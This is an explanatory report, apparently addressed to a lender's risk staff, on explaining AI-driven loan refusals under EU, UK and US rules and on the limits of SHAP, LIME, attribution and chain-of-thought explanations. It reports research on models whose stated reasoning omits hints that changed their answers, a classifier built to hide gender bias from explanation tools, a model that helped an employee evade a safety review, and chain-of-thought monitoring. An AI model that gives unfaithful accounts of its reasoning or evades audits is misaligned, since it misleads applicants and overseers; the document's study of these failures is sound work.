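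Colorado adopted rules in November 2026 that let people ask for human review of an adverse automated decision, to the extent commercially reasonable, and have wrong data corrected. The underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, although a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

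### In the EU, a score can be the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make such decisions in some circumstances, for example if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 15, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

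In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for a firm to avoid these duties by having an employee take the last step. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied her score. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, since the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

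The lender's model and its loan officers belong to one firm, so the case is not identical. But the officers confirm nearly every draft, and drawing strongly on a recommendation seems to matter just as much when it comes from inside the firm. The lender should assume that Article 22 applies unless it can show that its officers really assess the files.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would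 have changed the result. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Under this ruling, the lender could not answer an applicant by handing over the model's parameters, even if it had them. It also could not give "insufficient income" as the reason, because income was not the principle actually applied. International guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues sets a similar expectation for insurers, treating explaining claims decisions as especially important.

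Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in another chapter, so lawyers can argue about when it starts to apply.

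Lenders have little to gain from that argument. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers most personal loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review it.

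### The UK looks at what the loan officer does

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026, that allow most such decisions if the firm provides safeguards. The firm must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. These limits may affect the lender, because bank statements can show payments to a clinic or a church.

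A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase further, although ministers can do so in regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in guidance on AI that predates the Act that reviewers should not apply a recommendation routinely. It said they need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and should weigh all the data along with any other relevant factors. In June 2025 the office promised new guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice.

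If four officers shared the lender's 160 daily files, each would have about 12 minutes per file in an eight-hour day to read the bank statements, the letters, the credit record and the draft. This may be possible for simple files, but the lender would need evidence that the officers do it.

If the officers' involvement is meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, and British law has no general equivalent of the American duty to state the principal reasons. Giving a false reason is still risky. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses credit based on information from a credit reference agency must normally tell the applicant so and name the agency. A letter that gives income as the reason could easily omit this disclosure, even though the missed payment came from the credit record. A false reason also prevents the applicant from making an informed decision,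 which the Consumer Duty requires firms to help retail customers do.

### Telling applicants what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have led to a different outcome, such as "a debt 15% lower would have been approved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and see what they could change to get a better result. Their method searches for an altered application, x′, that minimises

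λ(f(x′) − y′)<sup>2</sup> + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application x′, y′ is the desired output, and d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The weight λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters compared with keeping the change small.

Because the model reads documents, not a fixed list of numbers, the lender's staff would have to change the debt everywhere it appears in the file, including the credit record and the monthly repayments in the bank statements. They would also need to run each version repeatedly, since the same file can produce different recommendations. Suppose the model approves the original file in 1 of 20 runs, the file with 10% less debt in 6 and the file with 15% less in 19. The lender then has good evidence that its sentence about 15% is true of the model's recommendation, without relying on the model's own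 account of its reasons.

The sentence can be true and still omit the main reason for the refusal. In this file, that reason was the missed payment, though a smaller debt would have outweighed it. A letter that mentioned only the debt would breach Regulation B, because it would omit a principal reason. The Court of Justice was more favourable to counterfactuals, but an explanation of the principles actually applied would presumably have to mention the missed payment too. The lender should therefore give the missed payment as the reason and add the debt figure as advice, since the applicant can reduce a debt but can't undo a missed payment unless the record is wrong.

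*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) points out that such advice can go wrong. A change that looks small in the data may be hard to make or may affect other parts of a person's life. An applicant who sells a car to repay the debt might have no way to get to work. The model may also change before the applicant returns. If the lender's provider updates it in the spring, someone who has cut the debt by 15% may be refused again and will reasonably feel misled. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, and a lender that puts a specific figure in a letter should expect the applicant to rely on it. The chief risk officer could require each letter to state how long the figure holds, and require the lender to honour it until then if nothing else in the application has changed.

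## Can measuring the influence of each input explain an output?

The lender's developers found the missed payment by changing one detail at a time and running the file again. Attribution methods do this more systematically, scoring each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Compliance teams already know these methods from ordinary credit models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which SHAP was one of the two explanation techniques that British financial firms used most. A validator who has to explain a language model will probably try SHAP first.

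### How SHAP shares out a refusal

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

Suppose the model usually refuses another applicant. The developers suspect that three things in the file matter: irregular income (A), an employer's letter (B) and a missed payment (C). They prepare eight versions of the file, one for each combination of the three, including none, and run each version many times to see how often the model refuses.

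| Left in the file | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "refuse" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The effect of irregular income depends on what else is in the file. It raises the probability by 0.10 if the missed payment is absent and by 0.40 if it is present. The Shapley value averages such effects over every order in which the inputs could join the file. Irregular income comes before the missed payment in three of the six orders and after it in the other three, so its score is halfway between 0.10 and 0.40, which is 0.25. The missed payment adds 0.20 without irregular income and 0.50 with it, so it scores 0.35. The letter never changes anything and scores 0. For n inputs, the score of input i is

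φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every combination S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the file contains only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For irregular income, the sum is 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.25.

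The three scores add up to 0.60, the difference between the output for the complete file (0.70) and the output for the file with none of the three (0.10). Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scoring method that matches the output in this way, gives an input missing from the case a score of zero, and never lowers an input's score when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

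The scores still leave out the most important fact about this refusal, which is that half of the increase in its probability arises only when both factors are present. Irregular income alone adds 0.10 and the missed payment alone adds 0.20, so if they acted separately the probability of refusal would be 0.40. It is actually 0.70, and the formula splits the extra 0.30 equally between the two factors. Someone who sees only the scores of 0.25 and 0.35 cannot detect this interaction, because a model in which irregular income always added 0.25 and the missed payment always added 0.35 would get the same scores. But deleting the missed payment would lower the probability of refusal to 0.20 in the actual model and only to 0.35 in the other.

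Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from international insurance guidance in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. Similarly, the lender could attribute 58% of this refusal to the missed payment and 42% to irregular income. The arithmetic would be right, but the applicant would not learn that half of the rise in the probability of refusal came from the two factors occurring together.

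### What LIME does

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other well-known method. LIME makes many copies of one input with random parts missing, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. With text, the parts are words, and the formula uses only a few of them so that a person can read it.

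One of their examples is still a good argument for attribution. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. The classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if a model responds in a highly non-linear way even to small changes around the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

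### Removing an input can mean several things

Both methods depend on comparing the output with and without an input, but a model usually needs a value in every field. Lundberg and Lee define removal as averaging the output over the values the missing inputs might have had, given the remaining inputs. Because this is hard to compute, a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and fills the gaps from other applicants' records, which can produce combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

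Changing the comparison group can even reverse the sign of an input's score. In a linear model with independent inputs, the score is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. If each missed payment adds 0.10 to the output and an applicant has missed two, the score for missed payments is +0.15 when the group averages half a missed payment and −0.10 when it averages three.

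When the input is text, the developers can delete a passage to measure its influence. But deleting the bank statements leaves an application with no evidence of income, which may itself be a reason to refuse. Replacing them with statements that show a steady salary would measure something different and give a different score.

The developers also have to decide what counts as one input. Suppose the missed payment appears in both the credit record and the bank statements, and either record alone has the full effect. If the developers treat them as separate inputs, the Shapley scores become 0.30 for irregular income and 0.15 for each record. Irregular income now heads the list, although the model has not changed. Deleting one record at a time is worse, because the remaining record still reveals the missed payment. Both records then score zero, and a refusal letter based on those scores would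 omit a principal reason.

Such overlap is normal in a loan file. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all the desirable properties, including faithfulness and stability. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a related failure from a single group of correlated inputs and recommends scoring such inputs together. If the developers score the two records as one input, the missed payment's score returns to 0.35, but they have to notice the duplication first.

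### Unstable scores and conflicting methods

A language model's randomness also affects its attribution scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the Shapley calculation uses the output for the same combination of inputs more than once, and that the scores add up to the correct total only if that output is the same each time. If the model is rerun each time, the total is generally wrong. Storing the first output and reusing it restores the correct total, but that output is still random, so a new calculation may produce different scores.

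If the developers ran each of the eight versions 20 times, irregular income would wrongly rank above the missed payment in about one in eight calculations. They could reduce this error with more runs, or avoid it by using the model's probabilities if the provider reports them.

Different methods can also disagree about the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods. The methods agreed less on German credit data with 20 inputs than on criminal justice data with seven, and generally even less on text. For a small neural network that classified news, most pairs of methods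 put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may be measuring different things. Deleting one input at a time from the complete file gives irregular income a score of 0.40 and the missed payment 0.50, while their Shapley scores are 0.25 and 0.35, and both pairs are correct. The danger is that an analyst may choose whichever correct answer is most convenient.

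### A biased model can pass the test

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that judged German loan applicants purely by gender. To hide this from LIME and SHAP, they trained a second program to tell real records from the altered copies that the two methods generate. Real applicants got the biased decision, while the altered copies got one based on loan payments as a share of income. Slack and colleagues report that neither method flagged the sensitive attribute as important for any test case, in this dataset or two others. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), looks for defences.

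The lender has no reason to deceive its own validator, but a supplier might. A milder version of the problem can occur without any deception, because attribution scores come partly from altered records, which are easy to tell from real ones and which the model would never receive in use. The model's response to a loan file with half its paragraphs missing may be a poor guide to how it treats complete files.

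### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use an input's score to answer the questions they usually have, such as whether a higher income would make approval more likely or whether the model uses a given input at all.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model merely adds up separate effects, each input's score depends on its own effect alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the real one. The proof needs two assumptions:

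- The input can vary over a range around the applicant's value, and the comparison group includes values outside the part of that range that the question is about.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these assumptions, any rule that relies only on the score satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

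Suppose the rule is meant to detect models in which a higher income would hurt the applicant. Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to flag these models, and specificity is the rate at which it is guaranteed not to flag the others. If the rule guarantees a sensitivity of 80%, it can guarantee a specificity of at most 20%. An analyst who ignored the score and answered "hurts" at random 80% of the time would do equally well.

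The proof works because a complete score also depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues hold any given behaviour near the applicant fixed and change the model elsewhere until the score reaches any number they choose. Two models can therefore have the same score for income but respond in opposite ways to a rise in the applicant's income.

This result concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't make every SHAP score worthless. It also applies most directly to quantities such as income. The proof doesn't cover a passage that is either in or out of the file, because that input has only two possible values. But the researchers' experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They trained small neural networks on five tables of data, including one about credit approval, and on three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close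 to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tables.

The theorems don't rule out every approach. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with an input, is reliable for extremely small changes. And anyone can answer a specific question by running the model on enough altered inputs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues test whether a model's output moves by more than 1% when ten inputs change by 5%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output does, with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs. That is half the lender's annual volume for one question about one applicant. A narrower question usually takes fewer runs, so it helps to decide what to ask before choosing a method.

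### How supervisors see the limits

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give supervisors a table of five limitations of explainability techniques. Three are inaccuracy, instability after small changes to the input, and explanations that seem plausible but mislead. Another is that explanations may not hold for a broader population, so 200 explained refusals would not show why the lender refuses people in general. The remaining limitation is the lack of ground truth. The lender can check its approvals against later defaults, but nobody has a set of correct attribution scores against which to check an explanation.

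The international insurance guidance suggests that insurers could make the use of SHAP or LIME a condition of deploying a complex system, as long as they recognise the methods' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, it suggests that insurers consider a simpler model.

### A page of reasons has no single score

The worked example had a number to divide among the inputs, the probability of "refuse". The page of reasons has no such number, so the software has to give each new page a score before it can measure any input's influence. In their experiments, Naudot and colleagues score each new output by its similarity to the original. This could fail badly for the lender, because a draft that recommends approval might describe the applicant's finances in almost the same sentences as one that recommends refusal, and the similarity score would barely reflect the changed recommendation.

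ContextCite, a method from 2024, instead uses the probability of the model's original answer. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, the software deletes random sets of source sentences, measures that probability each time and fits a simple linear formula to the results. This resembles LIME, but with sentences instead of words. But the score applies to the answer's exact wording, and the software needs probabilities that a rented service may not provide.

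The lender can avoid part of the problem by attributing only the recommendation or one sentence at a time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a way to test such attributions without access to the model's internals. The test runs the model once with only the selected source sentences and once without them. A second model then checks whether each new output still supports the original statement. If the attribution is faithful, the first output should support the statement and the second should not. The second model can also be wrong, so the validator has to check it too.

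The number of combinations to test doubles with each added input, so three inputs give eight combinations and 30 passages give more than a billion. LIME tests only a sample of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain one prediction of a conventional model with 5,000 runs, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Running a language model 5,000 times for each of the lender's applications would require 200 million calls a year. Naudot and colleagues tested a shortcut that covers a few neighbouring passages at a time, but showed that it can give different scores to two inputs that contribute equally.

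### Tracing an answer to its source passages

Many products attach citations to a generated answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, where the cited passage supports the statement, from contributive attribution, where the passage influenced the model. If the draft mentions a missed payment and cites the right line of the credit record, the officer can check the fact, but the citation doesn't show that the model refused because of the missed payment.

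Some methods save money by looking more at whether a source supports the answer and less at whether it influenced the answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that splits an answer into key points and has a language model judge which sources support each one, so the software does not need to regenerate the answer for every combination of sources. This may be all the lender needs to check facts, but it does not show which sources influenced the answer.

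Another shortcut uses attention weights, numbers inside a model that roughly indicate how it draws on earlier tokens. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), methods based on these weights were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. A model's own draft also becomes input as it writes, so a sentence such as "the applicant's income is irregular" can influence a later recommendation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these intermediate sentences. On two small open models, this approach beat the basic version of each method in all 40 tests, by 11% on average. This is a relative improvement, and the tests work by deleting sentences, so they share some weaknesses with the methods being tested.

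Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on three open models, before and after training the models on some of the source documents. Each question came with six passages, three of them from the training documents. The passage rankings from before and after training agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

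In the lender's case, the model's training data presumably did not include the applicant's bank statements, but it did include a great deal about lending. Deleting a paragraph in the lender's instructions on why missed payments matter may therefore leave the output unchanged, in which case the paragraph will score near zero. Trinh and colleagues treat such a score as a failure because the paragraph does support the answer, but one could equally say that the score correctly measures the text's influence and that people misread it. Either way, a low score does not mean that the idea in the passage played no part in the output.

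*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 patterns inside a language model with the effects of altering those patterns. The correlation was about 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of a pattern's effect and near zero for its direction. The study looked at internal patterns rather than passages in the model's input. If something similar holds for loan files, a score might give a rough idea of whether the employer's letter mattered, but not of whether it helped or hurt.

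### What belongs in the validation file

A validation file can safely report what happened when somebody changed a defined part of the input. For example, the model refused in 70 of 100 runs with the original input, but in only 20 of 100 after every mention of the missed payment was deleted. Another validator can repeat this test if the file records the model version, the service, the settings and the exact deletion. If the file includes attribution scores, it should also name the comparison group, give the range over repeated calculations, and report the joint effect of inputs that overlap or act together. In the worked example, irregular income and the missed payment together add 0.60, half of which appears only when both are present.

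High attribution scores are more useful than low ones. If the applicant's place of birth gets a high score and a rerun without it changes the recommendation, the lender has found a real problem, even if the scoring method is flawed. A score of zero doesn't show that the information had no influence, since another passage may carry the same information. The chief risk officer should therefore not accept attribution scores as proof that the system ignores gender or nationality.

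For refusal letters, the scores can help shortlist possible reasons, which the lender then has to test with reruns. Running the complete file 20 times, and then 20 times without each of three candidate reasons, takes 80 runs. If the lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, that makes 800,000 runs, or 20 times its normal volume. The lender may decide to test only complaints and a random sample. If so, the validation file should state that nobody has tested the reasons in the other letters.

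## Can the model's own explanation be trusted?

The explanation of a refusal that is easiest to obtain is the one the model writes. It comes with every draft and reads much like a credit analyst's note.

An executive may see two kinds of explanation from a model. The first is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are trained to write a lot of it. The second is a justification, which the model writes after its answer, either because its instructions ask for reasons or because someone later asks, "Why did you refuse this applicant?"

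The order of the recommendation and the reasons matters because the model calculates each token from the text before it. If the lender's draft opens with "Recommendation: refuse", the reasons below it can't have contributed to that word. The model produces reasons to fit the refusal, and would have produced reasons for approving if the software had selected "approve" instead. If someone asks a day later why the model recommended refusal, the software runs the old text through the model again and generates a likely reply.

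A chain of thought can influence the recommendation because its words become part of the model's input. But the model also processes the whole application at every step, so the missed payment can make "refuse" more likely without appearing in the reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two failures. A model may write reasoning to fit an answer that the prompt already determined, or it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers who examine models' internals have also found cases where a model's explanation differs from the computation it performed.

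### What happens when researchers plant the reason

Nobody knows the true cause of most outputs, so researchers test a model's explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a full explanation from the model should mention it.

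*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early test that Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. They wrote detailed reasoning for the answer but never mentioned the order of the options. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

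In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to general knowledge and graduate science questions, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a loan officer shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

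Young tested the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. In those runs, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict the rate well. The rate also varied by kind of hint, from 79% for answers supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to 54% for an expert's opinion and 36% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. A loan file can easily contain a hint similar to that claim, such as a record that the lender refused the same person a year ago.

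These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher counts. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Chen's, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even on identical outputs, one automated classifier found acknowledgement in 70% of cases and another in 83%. When the hint was the expert's opinion, they found it in 54% and 97%. Young's study is a single-author preprint with no check against human labels. A supplier that advertises a "faithfulness rate" should therefore have to explain how it measured the rate.

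Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question omits most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a lender, or anyone else, who reads only the final answer is less likely to learn what influenced it.

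### Contradictions nobody planted

Loan applications don't usually contain planted hints, so it matters whether the problem also occurs with ordinary questions. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions whose correct answers had to be opposite, and asked each model every question ten times.

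In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. It correctly answered no to the first question, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. It incorrectly answered no to the second as well, but its explanation was that places on different continents aren't meaningfully south of each other. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

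Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. They concede that the changed wording might instead have led the models to recall different facts, but they found signs that the leaning was present inside the models before the reasoning began.

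Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test but acknowledged only a quarter of Chen's hints, so a good score on one faithfulness test is weak evidence of a good score on another. As the river example shows, reviewing drafts one at a time can miss the problem because each argument seems reasonable until somebody compares the two. The lender's validator could look for the same pattern in pairs of similar files. If one draft calls freelance income "diversified" and approves the loan, while another calls nearly identical income "unstable" and refuses it, at least one explanation has left something out.

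### Explanations that help people predict

A more favourable test asks whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models classify short profiles, for example by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted how the first model would classify a similar profile, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The profiles in each pair differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

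gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation eliminates 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain information about how a model decides.

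In the same experiment, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men despite that explanation.

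On the income task, explanations were most likely to mislead when the second profile differed in education or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age did not affect that risk. This is somewhat reassuring about hidden bias, but less so about credit, because lenders give applicants' occupations a lot of weight. The profiles were also only a few lines long, and an explanation of a recommendation based on a year of bank statements could leave out much more.

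Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the kind of test that the lender's developers ran by hand. An AI agent selects an unexpected output, proposes causes, and makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, running the model repeatedly on each version. In one case, the agent investigated why a model had helped an employee evade a safety review and traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone who read only the employee's request would have missed that cause, and the lender's own instructions could have similar effects. With reasoning models, the agent found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, and some for which the chain of thought was unfaithful.

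Karvonen and colleagues put the cost at $1 to $2 per investigation, but investigating a loan file would cost more. Testing ten edits to a 20,000-token file, with 30 runs each, would use six million input tokens. At the researchers' figure of $5 per million for Claude Opus, that is $30 per refusal, so a lender with 10,000 refusals a year would pay $300,000.

### Whether chain of thought counts as explanation

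Barez and colleagues argue that researchers too readily treat chain of thought as showing how a model reaches its answers. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. They say that a faithful explanation must be logically sound, include all the relevant causes, and give reasons that the conclusion actually depends on. Current chains of thought often don't meet these conditions. For example, a model may miscalculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment, so the written steps can't be how it got the answer. They would keep chain of thought because it helps people communicate with models and find errors, but they don't consider it sufficient without separate verification.

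Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint experiments confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. A chain of thought may omit a hint because no short text can report everything that happens in a large network. When they repeated the hint test on three small models, it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. But when they replaced many of those chains with three dots, the answer changed in a fair share of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

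The researchers also sampled each answer many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that a model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a visual mark beside an option. The models almost never mention some influences and apparently leave out others by chance.

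This distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the lender much. Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons, so a letter that leaves out the missed payment is unlawful whether the model's account was false or incomplete. The sampling result does suggest that the lender could run a disputed file 16 times, collect every reason that appears in any draft, and test them all.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) takes a position between these two. The paper, whose authors include several OpenAI researchers, argued that chain of thought is a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Even incomplete reasoning can be useful for this, because an overseer who finds a plan to break a rule in the text has learned something important. The worry about fragility has since proved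 justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Barez and colleagues make the stronger argument when the decision is about a person. Monitoring a model's reasoning is useful if it reveals misconduct often enough to be worth reading, but a refusal letter has to give the correct reasons for refusing one particular applicant. Korbak's case for monitoring agents therefore doesn't support copying a model's reasons into letters. The reasoning of the supplier's next model may also be harder to read than that of the model the lender validated.

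### The validator may not see the reasoning

A lender that rents its model may be unable to read the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that customers do not receive the raw reasoning of Claude models. They can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return only an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer can't read. The customer still pays for every token of the original. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning on Amazon's service, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary.

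Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but the validator can't check this without the original reasoning. If a summary leaves out the missed payment, the validator can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summarising model dropped it. The lender can't rely on asking the model to copy its internal reasoning into the draft either, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse.

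Davies and Bearman acknowledge legitimate reasons for secrecy. Competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and independent verification bodies. An ordinary lender's validator would probably not qualify, so the lender would depend on what those outsiders publish.

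Public evidence on how faithful models' explanations are is currently limited. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its latest models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that do report faithfulness results, measure faithfulness differently, so the lender can't use their figures to choose between them. Mayne independently tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, but their makers have since replaced all three.

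A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own server can store the complete reasoning with each file. This helps staff investigate errors, but all the doubts above still apply to the stored text. A validator who has seen only summaries should say so in the validation report, so that the chief risk officer doesn't sign believing that somebody has read the model's reasoning.

### What to do with the reasons in a draft

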